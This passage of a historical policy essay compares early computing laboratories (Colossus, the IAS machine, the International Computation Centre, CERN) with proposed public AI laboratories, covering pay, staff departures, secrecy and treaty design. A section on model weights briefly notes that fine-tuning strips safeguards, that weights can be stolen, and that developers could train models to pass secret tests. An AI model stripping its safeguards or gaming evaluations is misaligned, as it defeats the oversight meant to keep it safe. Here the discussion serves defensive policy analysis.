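| Lincoln Laboratory | Olsen and Anderson, 1957 | TX-0 working, TX-2 well advanced | TX-2 running by 1958 |
| Tokyo University | Almost a dozen modellers, 1950s and early 1960s | No electronic computer at the weather agency until 1959 | Daily forecasts began in 1959 |

When people left seems to have mattered at least as much as how many left. Losing two people before EDVAC was built hurt that project more than losing 18 after BESK was finished hurt BESK's users. A working machine comes with programs, manuals and people who know how to repair it, while much of an unfinished design exists only in its designers' heads. Size also helped, since Lincoln Laboratory had other engineers who could take over and the University of Pennsylvania had few.

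Which country benefits from the later work of staff who leave depends on where they go. The United States benefited from nearly all the later work of Eckert, Norris and Olsen, because they started companies there and sold to its government. Japan benefited little from the work of Manabe, who took a job abroad. A government that pays for a laboratory to be independent should therefore worry less about staff who start a company nearby than about those who take a job abroad.

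### Pay at today's public AI bodies

The British government's AI Security Institute has gone further than most public bodies to compete for technical staff. Its 2025 job advertisements offered between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, £68,770 was ordinary civil service salary and the other £76,230 was a technical allowance outside the usual pay scale.

Frontier companies pay far more. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, the institute's top offer was about $193,000:

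1,500,000 ÷ 193,000 ≈ 7.8

OpenAI's average employee therefore received almost eight times as much in shares alone as the institute's best-paid technical staff received in total.

The gap was much smaller in the 1950s. In 1957 American companies offered new engineering graduates about $430 a month, or $5,160 a year. The federal grade for new graduates paid $3,670 to $4,480, and agencies could start engineers near the top because engineers were scarce. Industry therefore paid about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much. The two ratios are not quite comparable, since the 1957 ratio covers only beginners and the OpenAI ratio covers a whole company, whose shares could lose much of their value. But even if OpenAI's shares fell by half, its average award would still be about four times the institute's top offer.

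Interesting work or a secure job can make up for a pay difference of 20 or 40 per cent, and many engineers in the 1950s evidently thought it did. Fewer people will turn down eight times their salary, but some do. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. The institute can offer them early access to models from several competing companies and some influence over government policy, neither of which they could get at a single developer.

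People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American counterpart, then called the AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. The new administration was changing the institute's purpose at the time, so higher pay is at most part of the explanation. The departing engineers in Stockholm had also worked for a government that was changing its mind about what it wanted from them.

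### Leaving state-backed laboratories to found AI companies

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit with support from the city and national governments, has been something like a Chinese Lincoln Laboratory. In 2021 it released a very large model called WuDao 2.0. Tang Jie, who led the work, had already helped found Zhipu AI out of Tsinghua University. Yang Zhilin, another contributor, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Both companies became leading developers of open models, and Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

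The academy still operates, but it has concentrated on open software, data and research models, while the companies now compete to build the most capable systems. This was a success if the Chinese government wanted strong Chinese developers, but it left the government without a public laboratory at the frontier. The result was probably easier to accept because the companies stayed in Beijing.

Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute lost several of the people behind Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023. That year they founded a company called Adaptive ML, with its main office in Paris; Julien Launay was among them. The institute continued to release Falcon models, but the largest in its 2025 family had 34 billion parameters, compared with 180 billion for the largest in 2023. This may have been a choice and not a result of the departures, because smaller models are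 cheaper to run and can be better than older large ones.

### What EFAI could offer

EFAI cannot outbid companies such as OpenAI for staff. Employing 200 researchers and engineers at a total cost of €300,000 each would cost €60 million a year, or 30 per cent of a €200 million budget. Matching OpenAI's average stock award for the same 200 people would cost about €260 million, more than the whole budget. As a non-profit, EFAI should at least be able to set its own salaries rather than add an allowance to a civil service scale.

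EFAI could decide who will own inventions before it hires anyone. Some researchers will hope to turn their projects into companies. EFAI could let them do so on published terms, while keeping a permanent right to use and publish whatever they developed with public computers. It could easily repeat Pender's mistake if the private partners asked for stricter terms once a project looked valuable, so the contract should prevent either side from changing the terms during a project.

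The rules should also cover people who supervise the laboratory. Velander may have believed he was helping Swedish computing when he told Facit about the engineers' discontent, but a board member should not be able to join a company that is recruiting the laboratory's staff. A waiting period of a year or so would be reasonable. A long ban on researchers joining competitors would probably do more harm than good, because it would discourage the best candidates from coming.

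Higher pay would do little to keep staff whose work is blocked. BESK had been in service for only 26 months when its designers' move to Facit became known. If EFAI finishes a promising model in 2029, its researchers will want to know fairly soon whether they can train a larger one, but the seven governments may still be discussing whether to renew funding. The governments could set aside computing time for a second project at the start and release it if the first passes an agreed test.

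Even then, many people will leave. American supercomputing centres plan for this by hiring young researchers for a few years around each new machine, knowing that many will go to industry. EFAI could do the same, and share some senior posts with universities so that people can leave the laboratory without leaving the field or the country. Departures are most dangerous in the middle of a large project. At least two people should understand each essential part of a training system before the run begins, and a modest bonus for staying until it ends would cost much less than starting again.

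## Deciding what to keep secret

A laboratory's sponsor can forbid former staff to use or mention what they learned there. The British government imposed such a ban on the builders of Colossus, its wartime codebreaking machine, for about thirty years. The American armed services funded the IAS machine in Princeton, but its designers gave their plans to anyone who wanted them.

A sponsor can hide four things about a machine, and hiding each does a different kind of harm. Hiding its existence stops other people from learning that such a machine is possible. Hiding its design stops them from copying it or finding its faults. Hiding its use does less harm to other builders, but it keeps the public from knowing what it paid for. Hiding the staff's experience hurts the staff, who cannot prove what they can do.

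| Machine | Existence | Design | Use | Staff's experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Secret until the 1970s | Secret until the 1970s, in part until much later | Secret, with full details only from 2000 | Secret until the 1970s |
| Atlas, built for the US Navy | Secret, but a version was on sale from 1951 | Largely public from 1951 | Secret | The company could sell it |
| IAS machine | Public | Public | Weapons calculations secret | Public |

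### What Colossus did

The German high command sent its most important messages by teleprinter, through a twelve-wheel cipher machine. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park called the cipher Tunny, and to read a message they had to know where each wheel had started. In November 1942 the mathematician Bill Tutte found a way to work this out by counting. The first two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so there were 1,271 possible pairs of starting positions. For each pair, someone had to run through several thousand characters and count how often two patterns agreed. The pair with the highest count was probably the right one, but nobody could do this by hand for every message.

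The first counting machine, Heath Robinson, compared two loops of paper tape, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns. The tapes were hard to keep in step. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, realised that valves could generate the wheel patterns inside the machine, which would then need only the message tape. *The Design of Colossus* (Flowers, 1983) reports that Bletchley Park doubted that so many valves could be reliable. Flowers knew from telephone equipment that valves rarely failed if nobody switched them off.

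The first Colossus had about 1,600 valves and read 5,000 characters a second. Some histories date it to 1943 because it passed trials that December, but *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) dates its first job at Bletchley Park to 5 February 1944. By March it was handling about 15 messages a day, compared with one for each Robinson. Later versions had 2,400 valves and tested five wheel positions at once. Ten Colossi were working when Germany surrendered. Colossus found wheel settings, and people and other machines did the rest of the decryption.

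Colossus did not store its program. Howard Campaigne, an American naval codebreaker who used it, wrote in a foreword to Flowers's article, "Nor did any of us see that possibility."

### What the government destroyed and kept

Staff dismantled eight Colossus computers at Bletchley Park, and the codebreaking service, later renamed GCHQ, kept two until about 1960. *Did Turing collaborate on the Colossus?*, in Communications of the ACM, rejects the popular story that Winston Churchill ordered every Colossus destroyed, citing Tony Sale, who rebuilt one.

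Haigh and Priestley found that this followed a June 1945 plan by Max Newman, who ran the section that used the machines. He proposed keeping two and saving the counters and tape readers from the others for computer research at NPL "and elsewhere". He thought the remaining racks were useless for anything but Tunny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, some of the panels reached his new laboratory in Manchester with all trace of their original purpose removed.

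Flowers later recalled burning his drawings and records in a boiler fire on orders, and called it a terrible mistake. Sale dated the burning of the drawings to 1960, so GCHQ had probably kept its own set. Losing the drawings mattered more than losing the machines, because an engineer in 1950 could have learned a great deal from the circuits even with no use for a machine built to help break the Tunny cipher.

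In 1945 Gordon Radley told his Post Office research staff that Colossus had to stay secret for the sake of national defence in a future war. Other countries might go on using similar ciphers, and the design of Colossus would have revealed its purpose, because its circuits imitated the wheels of a particular cipher machine. This argument became weaker every year, but in 1970 security officials still refused when Donald Michie, a former Bletchley codebreaker, asked them to release some of the information.

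That year the computer scientist Brian Randell came across the story by accident. He had written about a little-known Irish inventor and was turning his leftover material into a series of papers on early computers when someone asked why he had so little on Turing (Ward, 2013, *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*). He published what Turing's colleagues would tell him in *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers* (1972). The government released a few captioned photographs in October 1975.

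### What Flowers could not say

Flowers went back to designing electronic telephone exchanges. He was over 70 and retired by 1977, when Newcastle University gave him an honorary degree for Colossus and he discussed it in a recorded interview. His former colleague Jork Andrews overstates the restriction in a letter reprinted in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2012), which says that Flowers could not speak about Colossus to anyone until 1981.

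The best-known story about the harm to Flowers is probably the least reliable. Wikipedia's *Tommy Flowers* reports that the Bank of England refused him a loan to build a similar machine because it did not believe one could work. He could not reply that he had already built several. The Bank of England would be an odd place to ask for such a loan. The same article says he paid for part of Colossus himself, but Haigh and Priestley found that managers on both sides had supported and funded the work.

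In 1964 the Post Office moved Flowers out of telephone switching, and he soon left for a private company. Andrews thought the managers responsible probably knew nothing about Colossus, but he also gives a technical reason for the move. Flowers wanted to switch ordinary speech signals through single wires, and Andrews believed a large exchange built this way would always be too noisy. Flowers's old team succeeded by turning speech into digital pulses, and his new employer eventually dropped his system too. If his managers had known about Colossus, they might have treated him more kindly, but knowing about it would not have reduced the noise in his exchange.

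Secrecy more clearly limited Flowers's recognition. Boon (2020), in *'Research is the Door to Tomorrow'*, a history of the Post Office laboratory, notes that Flowers and others received honours but could not publish their wartime work to attract new patrons, as academic scientists did. She also shows that secrecy was already harming staff during the war. Radley blamed lower efficiency and morale on dividing the work into sealed compartments, and several young engineers asked to join the armed forces because nobody would tell them what their work was for.

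### What NPL did not know

NPL may have undervalued ACE because most of its staff had never heard of Colossus. In his design report, Turing mentioned only that he had much experience of electronic circuits. He could not tell the committee that people he knew had kept thousands of valves running day and night.

NPL's decisions do not suggest that the secrecy around Colossus mattered much. The committee approved ACE unanimously. If its members doubted valves, they had a better example than Colossus in ENIAC, which had nearly 18,000 valves and which the US Army announced in the month Turing presented his design. Some people at NPL may also have had a hint of the war work. E. T. Goodwin, a mathematician there, understood that Newman, who knew all about it, had recommended Turing to Womersley.

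The serious technical doubt about ACE concerned its memory. According to a report of the November 1946 meeting with the radar establishment, printed in *Early British Computers*, ACE had an elaborate paper design but no solution for storing information. Colossus could not have settled that doubt, because it kept its data on paper tape and had very little electronic memory.

NPL's ignorance could have done more harm when it was choosing engineers. A director who knew what Chandler and Coombs had done on Colossus might have fought harder to borrow them full-time from the Post Office, though the telephone service would still have wanted them. Nobody has established how much Darwin, NPL's director, knew about their work.

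### Did secrecy cost Britain an industry?

The philosopher Jack Copeland makes the boldest version of this claim. In a book that Haigh and Priestley quote, he suggests that if eight Colossi had been in public hands from 1945, the internet and the personal computer might have arrived a decade or more earlier. He assumes that Turing, Newman and Flowers would quickly have adapted the machines for science.

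Newman, who knew the Colossus machines well, wanted them for parts. The Americans turned down a Colossus but were keen to have a Robinson, which was slower but could compare any two tapes. GCHQ spent years trying to adapt its two Colossi to other tasks, with mixed results. None of this suggests that a university could have turned a Colossus into a useful scientific computer.

The stronger argument is about knowledge, but the people who had it could still build computers as long as they did not say where they had learned how. Randell traces three British projects to the wartime group: ACE, Newman's laboratory at Manchester, and MOSAIC. Copeland himself says in *Colossus: Its Origins and Originators* (2004) that Colossus inspired both Turing's design and Newman's laboratory. F. C. Williams recalled that neither he nor Tom Kilburn knew "the first thing about computers" when they arrived in Manchester.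 Newman explained the subject to them by comparing memory to houses with addresses, without having to mention codebreaking.

Flowers told Randell in 1972 that his group had the know-how to go straight ahead with stored-program computers once it heard of them, but that "lack of funds" stopped it. Secrecy may have contributed to the shortage, because a group that cannot describe its greatest success will find it harder to raise money. But *Early British Computers* doubts that industry could have exploited even a finished national computer in 1948, when the country was still rationing food and petrol.

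Britain did have a computer industry, which lost its lead at home in the 1960s to companies with larger markets. Publishing the Colossus circuits in 1945 probably would not have prevented that. Secrecy probably did some damage outside the wartime group, though. Many engineers distrusted valves, and Coombs (1983) recalls in *Making of Colossus* that one told him, "Nasty things. They break." News of Colossus might have changed such engineers' minds in the summer of 1945, about six months before ENIAC did.

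### Three open channels

The most influential document of the period was the EDVAC report, which von Neumann wrote in the spring of 1945. Herman Goldstine, the Army's liaison officer, began sending out copies that June, while ENIAC was still classified. The report described the logic of a stored-program computer but included little about electronics, an omission the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to American restrictions. The restrictions may have helped the report spread, because readers could implement the logic with whatever parts were available. Turing cited the report in his proposal for ACE.

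Circulating the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC" harmed Eckert and Mauchly. It named only von Neumann as author, though many of the ideas came from the whole group. In 1947 the Army's lawyers decided that circulating the report had counted as publication, so it was too late to patent what it described.

The Moore School lectures at the University of Pennsylvania ran from 8 July to 31 August 1946. About thirty invited people from universities, companies and government attended. Besides Wilkes, they included Samuel Alexander, who led the work on SEAC at NBS, and David Rees, a Bletchley veteran whom Newman sent from Manchester. Students could question the designers, which readers of the report could not do, and hear about unsolved problems.

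The IAS group went furthest in sharing its work. From June 1946 it issued a series of reports on the logic, programming and engineering of its machine, and it put its ideas in the public domain. Other laboratories could therefore start work before the IAS machine was finished. I. J. Good, who had worked with Newman at Bletchley and Manchester, traced Manchester's later computers back through Colossus to Turing's 1936 paper, but added that "the main influence was from the IAS plans".

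The sponsors of the IAS machine gave up control over who could build one. Soviet engineers could read the same reports as engineers in Illinois. The Army and Navy could tolerate this because they kept the machine's uses secret rather than its design. A Los Alamos team ran its hydrogen bomb calculation in Princeton in 1951, but a reader of the IAS reports would have learned nothing about the bomb.

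### From Atlas to the 1101

The Navy's codebreakers also learned from the open lectures in Philadelphia. They sent James Pendergrass, who wrote a classified report on how a general-purpose computer could break codes. His report is almost certainly the memorandum that the computer scientist Donald Knuth described to Randell in 1972. Knuth, who had once had access to the secret literature, believed that a memorandum by someone at the lectures had led to government support for computers in America.

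The Navy gave the job of building Atlas to Engineering Research Associates (ERA), the company its former codebreakers had founded, as Task 13. In December 1951, a year after delivering Atlas, ERA announced an altered version for general sale, with official clearance. It called this version the 1101, which is 13 in binary.

Hardly anyone bought the 1101, but Remington Rand, the company's new owner, sold around twenty of the 1103, the commercial version of a later codebreaking computer. The arrangement was still much better for the engineers than what happened to Flowers, because they could show customers a working computer and explain how it worked, as long as they did not reveal what problems its first customer had used it to solve.

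ERA could do this because Atlas was a general-purpose machine. A foreign government that studied its instructions for adding and comparing numbers would not have learned which codes the Navy was reading. Britain could hardly have sold a Colossus on the same terms, but it could have let Flowers say that he had run a machine with 2,400 valves reliably for months. The telephone equipment he was allowed to mention was weaker evidence. It had at least 3,000 valves, but only three or four on each line, so one failure would have disturbed a single line rather than a whole calculation.

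### Why model weights are different

In AI, the training method corresponds roughly to a computer's design, and the model weights to a finished machine that anyone can copy almost for free. Atlas was safe to sell because it was general-purpose, but generality makes a powerful model's weights more dangerous to publish. Someone who bought an 1101 still needed to know how to break a code, whereas a model may also give whoever downloads it knowledge they lack, such as how to attack computer networks or make a pathogen more dangerous.

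A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove many safeguards with a little further training. In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported a partial remedy in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. The remedy therefore mainly helps against users who could not find the material themselves.

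Keeping weights secret is partly a matter of their size. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. If the laboratory lets data leave its secure machines at no more than one megabyte a second, copying the model would take:

671,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 671,000 seconds, or nearly eight days

Guards would have that long to notice a theft. Anthropic announced a limit of this kind in May 2025 but did not expect its protections to stop the most capable states. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that preventing theft by those states may be impossible without government help.

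Limits on data do not protect a training method, which may fit on a few pages or in one researcher's memory. To keep a method secret, a laboratory has to restrict what its staff publish and say, which harms them as secrecy harmed Flowers.

### What each proposal would have to hide

EFAI needs very little secrecy at first. If it publishes its methods, code and small models, other laboratories can check and copy them, as they did with the IAS machine. Publishing should also make researchers easier to recruit, because they would have a public record to show their next employer. At its reported size, EFAI may never train a model whose weights need protection.

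EFAI should still decide in advance who can stop a release. The private partners should not make that decision alone, because they might call a model dangerous when they want to hold it back for its value. If EFAI did have to protect a model's weights, it would probably need separate machines, because many research groups share Europe's public supercomputers.

EFAI would face its hardest case if its researchers found a method that made very capable models much cheaper to train. Publishing the method would help careful and careless developers alike, and securing EFAI's own weights would not stop anyone else from using the method. An open laboratory could delay publication while others prepared defences, but it cannot promise both complete openness and control over what people do with its results.

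The Genesis Mission could often follow the IAS pattern. The Energy Department could publish a model for designing materials while keeping its weapons calculations secret. But users might extract some classified weapons data from a model trained on it, so the model's weights would need the same protection as the data.

Britain's programme needs different secrecy rules for each of its parts. OpenBind is useful because it publishes its data. The companies the government invests in will mostly want to keep their weights private. The AI Security Institute has to protect the unreleased models that developers let it test. It also has to keep some of its test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them.

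The American commission's AGI project could not hide its existence, because Congress would have to fund it publicly. It would need to keep its model weights secret, and probably its methods, since the aim is to stay ahead of China. MAGIC would also have to protect both, because its monopoly would end if another developer obtained them. With this secrecy, either project would lose most outside criticism of its safety work.

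At Bletchley Park, for example, almost everyone cleared to know about one technical dispute had a side in it. In 1942 and 1943, engineers from the Post Office and the radar establishment designed rival electronic units for a new machine for breaking Enigma. The machine did not work, so nobody could test either unit, and the argument went on for months. Boon quotes a senior codebreaker's complaint that Radley was "acting as a salesman" for his laboratory.

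Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent channel for technical staff in a government AGI project. The project would have to resolve each concern, not just record it, and a representative could speak for the person who raised it, to keep them anonymous. She also proposes internal auditors and stronger whistleblower protection. These measures would help most when someone inside has noticed a fault. To help catch faults that everyone inside has missed, the project should also publish whatever safety methods it can describe without revealing how to build the model, and let outsiders try to break them on smaller systems.

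## Founding a laboratory shared by several states

When several states own a laboratory, they have to agree on its site, budget and voting rights before work can start. The United Nations began considering a shared computing laboratory in October 1946, seven months after NPL approved ACE. The treaty creating the laboratory, named the International Computation Centre, took effect in November 1961. By then British organisations alone had more than 200 computers, and CERN, the physics laboratory that also grew out of UNESCO in those years, had two large accelerators running.

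### From a UN resolution to a convention

The idea began with a resolution on international research laboratories, passed by the UN's Economic and Social Council on 3 October 1946. Computing seemed a natural subject for one because, according to *unesco and informatics* (2005), well-informed people around 1950 thought the world might need only a handful of computers.

The first difficulty was where to put the centre. Bruderer's *In Pursuit of an International Computation Center in Europe* describes how a UN committee favoured the Mathematisch Centrum in Amsterdam, but UNESCO, the UN's science and education agency, invited bids in November 1949. Institutes in Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Denmark applied, all hoping for money towards their own computing. Denmark withdrew the next spring to work with Sweden, and Switzerland withdrew in autumn 1951. Herman Goldstine, von Neumann's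 colleague in Princeton, recommended Rome, although he doubted the institute there knew enough about electronic computers.

Countries could support the centre in a debate without committing themselves to it. When the UN Economic and Social Council discussed it in Geneva on 24 August 1951, the delegates of Pakistan, Iran, France and Britain all spoke in favour (*Official Records, Thirteenth Session, 517th Meeting*, 1951). None of the four was among the ten countries that signed the convention.

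Belgium, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Italy, Japan, Mexico and Turkey signed the treaty to establish an International Computation Centre in Paris on 6 December 1951. Liberia followed within a week and the Netherlands a month later. All ten signed subject to ratification or acceptance at home. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, printed the full text as *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Internationaal Rekencentrum* (1952).

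The convention gave the centre three equally important purposes: research, education, and a computing and advisory service. Goldstine had recommended only a service. The centre was to give priority to its members' needs, especially those of members with limited resources. Its seat was in Rome, but its General Assembly could set up laboratories elsewhere and had to spread them fairly around the world.

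Each member state had one vote in the assembly, as did UNESCO, and a simple majority decided most questions. The assembly met every two years to set the programme and the basis of the budget. This was slow for computing, given that SEAC had gone from approval to regular service in that time. Between sessions, a council of six elected members and a UNESCO representative supervised the director. The convention rightly forbade the director and staff to take instructions from any government.

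Members paid one of five flat annual fees, based on their share of UNESCO's budget. A country that paid less than 0.5 per cent of that budget owed the centre $2,000 a year, and one that paid 15 per cent or more owed $20,000. The assembly could raise all the fees proportionally by a two-thirds vote. In return, members got some free computing.

Even if all ten signatories had paid the top rate, the centre would have received only $200,000 a year, a fifth of what Whirlwind cost at its height. Most of them were modest contributors to UNESCO, so the real total would probably have been well under $100,000. The University of Illinois offered to build a copy of its ILLIAC computer for $120,000, which would have taken more than a year of the centre's income, not counting the salaries of the staff to run it.

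### Why states stayed out

The convention would take effect once any ten states had joined. By November 1952 only Japan had ratified. In January 1957 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *International Computation Centre* (1957) urged European governments to ratify "forthwith", and noted that Italy and Belgium had already done so. No other Council member had. The convention entered into force on 28 November 1961, after a wait of almost ten years. Both Dodis' *Convention for the Establishment of the International Computation Center* (1951), a Swiss diplomatic record, and the Dutch government give that date.

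The countries that knew most about computers had the least reason to join. In the 1951 debate, Britain's delegate said that his country had helped draw up the plan but did not expect much direct benefit for some time. He predicted that the centre would in practice be regional, run by the countries that felt a need for it. Britain did not sign, and neither did the United States, which had more computers than any other country. France was still paying for Couffignal's machine, which may have made a shared one look unnecessary.

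Countries that had wanted to host the centre lost interest when they could not. The Netherlands signed the convention but apparently never ratified it, since the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the establishment of the International Computation Centre* (1951) lists no date on which it took effect there. Switzerland's official reason for withdrawing was that its technical university in Zurich had rented a computer, Konrad Zuse's Z4, and had learned enough to build its own. Bruderer suspects that the Swiss government also wanted to improve its chances of hosting CERN.

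States had no reason to ratify quickly, because a state that ratified early got nothing until nine others had followed. Meanwhile, it could spend the same money at home, and even Italy, the host, did so. The Rome institute had expected generous support through UNESCO. When the money did not come, Italy's research council bought a Ferranti Mark I Star from Manchester as a national computer. The institute inaugurated it on 14 December 1955, six years before the International Computation Centre, which was to be based in Rome, legally existed.

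Other countries also got computers without waiting for the shared laboratory. Among the signatories, the Netherlands had a working computer by 1954, Israel by 1955 and Japan by 1956, and Mexico's national university installed an IBM machine in 1958. Poland, which had not signed, started building its XYZ-1 in 1957 and finished it in 1958. Blachman (1961), in *the state of digital technology in europe*, found the XYZ-1 fully loaded, running three shifts a day on problems from all over the country.

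Iraq and Liberia still could not afford a computer of their own in 1961. But a computer in Rome would not have helped them much, because without data networks their scientists would have had to travel there or send their problems by post. The centre had been most useful, in principle, to medium-sized European countries in about 1952, but they were also the first that could do without it.

### A provisional centre, and what followed

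In October 1956 a meeting of experts in Rome recommended opening a provisional centre at once. UNESCO's *Fourth report to the Consultative Assembly* (1957) explains that a country could join it either by ratifying the convention or by paying its contribution. The provisional centre started work in 1957. Its preparatory committee proposed a large scientific conference on information processing, which UNESCO held in Paris in 1959. The provisional centre thus achieved something useful within two years, without a treaty in force. If UNESCO had set up the provisional centre in 1952, it might have given several countries their first access to a computer.

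The permanent centre opened in January 1962. The *Meeting papers* of its first General Assembly include provisional rules of procedure and a draft budget for 1962–63, which a laboratory would normally settle in its first weeks. By 1969 the centre had so little to do that it was close to shutting down. Its managers turned it into the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which advised governments on computer policy and trained people, mostly in developing countries. UIA's *Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI)* places the change between 1969 and 1974.

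The bureau identified a real need, and at its peak in 1985 it had 43 members. But its only rich members were France, Italy and Spain, which supplied most of the money. Meanwhile, UNESCO was setting up a rival programme funded from its regular budget, so governments did not have to pay a separate subscription for it. France left the bureau in 1985, Spain left the next year, and several poorer members stopped paying. When the bureau closed in 1988, it had 108 employees and debts of $20 million, which UNESCO refused to take over.

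Bruderer calls the original project largely a failure. He reports that another historian, David Nofre, argues that the competition to host the centre helped spread computer technology to Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Bruderer disagrees about Switzerland because he thinks the project considerably delayed the country's own computer, ERMETH. Both could be right about different countries, since preparing a bid taught people about computers, but waiting for the result gave them a reason not to build one.

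### How CERN was founded

UNESCO had much more success with physicists. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded its General Conference to help countries set up regional laboratories. Several well-connected European physicists took up the idea, including Edoardo Amaldi in Italy, Francis Perrin at the French atomic energy commission and Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science department. They wanted a particle accelerator bigger than any in Europe and were prepared to share it, whereas each institute that bid for the computation centre wanted the machine for itself.

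On 17 December 1951, eleven days after the computation conference ended, UNESCO opened a conference on nuclear physics in the same city. Eleven European countries signed a short agreement in February 1952, without waiting for a full treaty. It created a provisional council with money for planning and took effect that May. Britain did not sign, but it sent observers and some money, and later became a full member.

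The provisional council appointed groups to design two accelerators, and many of their members kept working at their home universities. In August 1952 some of them visited Brookhaven, an American laboratory, and learned of a new way to arrange magnets that kept the particle beam much narrower. The group gave up its safe design for a machine of about 10 billion electronvolts and eventually built one that reached 28 billion. The convention that governments signed in 1953 allowed this change because it required only a machine above 10 billion. As in computing, the technology changed while the treaty was still being prepared, but CERN already had engineers at work who could change the design.

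In October 1952 the council chose Geneva over sites near Paris, Copenhagen and Arnhem. Opponents in Geneva forced a local referendum, and in June 1953 voters supported the laboratory by 16,539 to 7,332. Twelve states signed the convention on 1 July 1953.

CERN's rule for entry into force was much better than requiring ratification by any ten states. It required ratification by at least seven states, including Switzerland, that together covered at least 75 per cent of the budget. Budget shares depended on national income. France and Britain would each pay 23.84 per cent, West Germany 17.70 per cent and Greece 0.97 per cent. The ten states other than France and West Germany covered only 58.46 per cent, so the laboratory could not legally begin until France or West Germany ratified. Both did so on 29 September 1954, and the convention took effect that day, 15 months after it was signed.

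Construction had already started in Geneva in May. The first accelerator ran in 1957 and the larger one in November 1959. The founders expected to spend about 120 million Swiss francs over seven years. That was roughly $4 million a year, at least twenty times what the computation centre could have collected from its ten signatories.

Each member of CERN had one vote, regardless of what it paid. The seven smallest contributors together paid 19.4 per cent of the budget and could have formed a simple majority, although the most important decisions, including budgets, needed two-thirds. The large states accepted this partly because they could not easily get what CERN offered anywhere else. France built an accelerator of 3 billion electronvolts by 1958, and Britain had one of 7 billion in 1963, but neither country could afford one as powerful as CERN's. A member that left lost its say over an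 accelerator it could not replace. Spain did leave at the end of the 1960s, mainly over the cost, and came back in 1983.

### A shared computer with daily users

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts shows that states can share a computer as successfully as they can share a particle accelerator. National weather services already had their own computers and were forecasting a day or two ahead. Forecasting up to ten days ahead required observations from the whole world and a faster computer than most of them could justify buying.

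European states signed the centre's convention in October 1973, and it took effect on 1 November 1975. An interim staff was at work near London from 1974, so work did not have to wait for the convention to take effect. The centre leased a computer at first, then installed one of the early Cray-1 supercomputers, and began regular forecasts on 1 August 1979.

| | Computation centre | CERN | Weather centre |
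|---|---|---|---|
| Convention signed | December 1951 | July 1953 | October 1973 |
| Wait for entry into force | 120 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| Ratifications needed | Any ten states | Seven states, including the host, with 75% of the budget | Two-thirds of signatories, including the host, with 80% of the budget |
| Provisional work began | 1957 | 1952 | 1974 |
| How members pay | Five flat bands | In proportion to national income | In proportion to national income |
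| What members share | A general computing service | Particle accelerators | Daily forecasts and computer time |

The technology the weather centre depended on changed as quickly as that of the 1950s, and its members could all buy computers. The centre survived because its members needed its forecasts, whichever computer produced them, so it could replace its computer every few years without having to find a new purpose. Every weather service could compare the centre's forecasts with its own and with the actual weather, so the members knew what they were paying for. The centre also lets member states use about a quarter of its computing capacity for their own work, which gives them a second reason to stay. In February 2025 it began running its own AI forecasting model alongside its traditional one.

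The weather centre's example suggests that the International Computation Centre might have lasted as a research laboratory or as a supplier of a specific result. Its founders instead set it up to address the general shortage of computers, so it had no function left once the shortage ended.

### EFAI's seven states

EFAI has started with a small group, as CERN did. Élysée names seven governments, which don't have to wait for the other twenty members of the European Union. Bertuzzi reported in January that 30 leading researchers backed the Franco-German plan from which EFAI appears to have grown. But endorsing a plan is easier than doing the technical work, as scientists did when they designed CERN's accelerator, and it would be more encouraging if some of the 30 agreed to work at EFAI.

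EFAI's timetable leaves no room for a treaty. The start date that Telecompaper gives is only four to seven months after the launch. CERN needed 15 months between signature and entry into force, and that was fast. If the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year, it rises nearly fivefold in 15 months:

3.5^(15/12) ≈ 4.8

A non-profit like the one Libnanews describes could avoid this delay, because governments can found a company or association under one country's law without ratification by seven parliaments. The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a non-profit company under German law with about a dozen partner countries. However, a government can leave more easily when it has no treaty commitment. The founders could offset this by committing to fixed contributions for the first five years, the same period as the private partners' promises.

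CERN's practice of sharing costs by national income would suit EFAI's money but would need some changes for its computers. If the seven states divided the reported 100 million GPU-hours a year in proportion to their 2024 gross domestic product, Germany would contribute about 37 million hours, France 25 million, Italy 19 million, the Netherlands 10 million, Poland 7 million, Finland 2 million and Luxembourg less than one million. The machines are not distributed that way. The LUMI supercomputer in Finland has nearly 12,000 AI chips and, running nonstop, could supply slightly more than 100 million hours a year by itself. But LUMI belongs to a European consortium, so Finland could not simply hand it over, and an hour on its 2022 chips is worth less than an hour on JUPITER's.

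The founders therefore need to agree on a price for an hour on each machine. States with spare computers could then contribute hours, and the others could pay in cash. At €2 an hour, the total would be worth €200 million a year, of which Germany would owe about €73 million and Luxembourg about €1.5 million. Without an agreed price, each government will be tempted to offer whatever hours nobody else wants and count them at full value. CFG listed "effective resource sharing structures" among its conditions for the earlier plan's success, and this one is probably the hardest to meet.

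One vote per state would produce almost the same imbalance as at CERN. Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland could outvote Germany, France and Italy, although they have only about 20 per cent of the seven countries' combined income. Germany might accept this for scientific questions but not for the budget. The weather centre requires both a majority of states and a majority of contributions for some of its largest decisions, and EFAI could do the same. EFAI should leave the choice of experiments and the timing of training runs to the director, because research changes every month, too often for a council that meets twice a year to manage.

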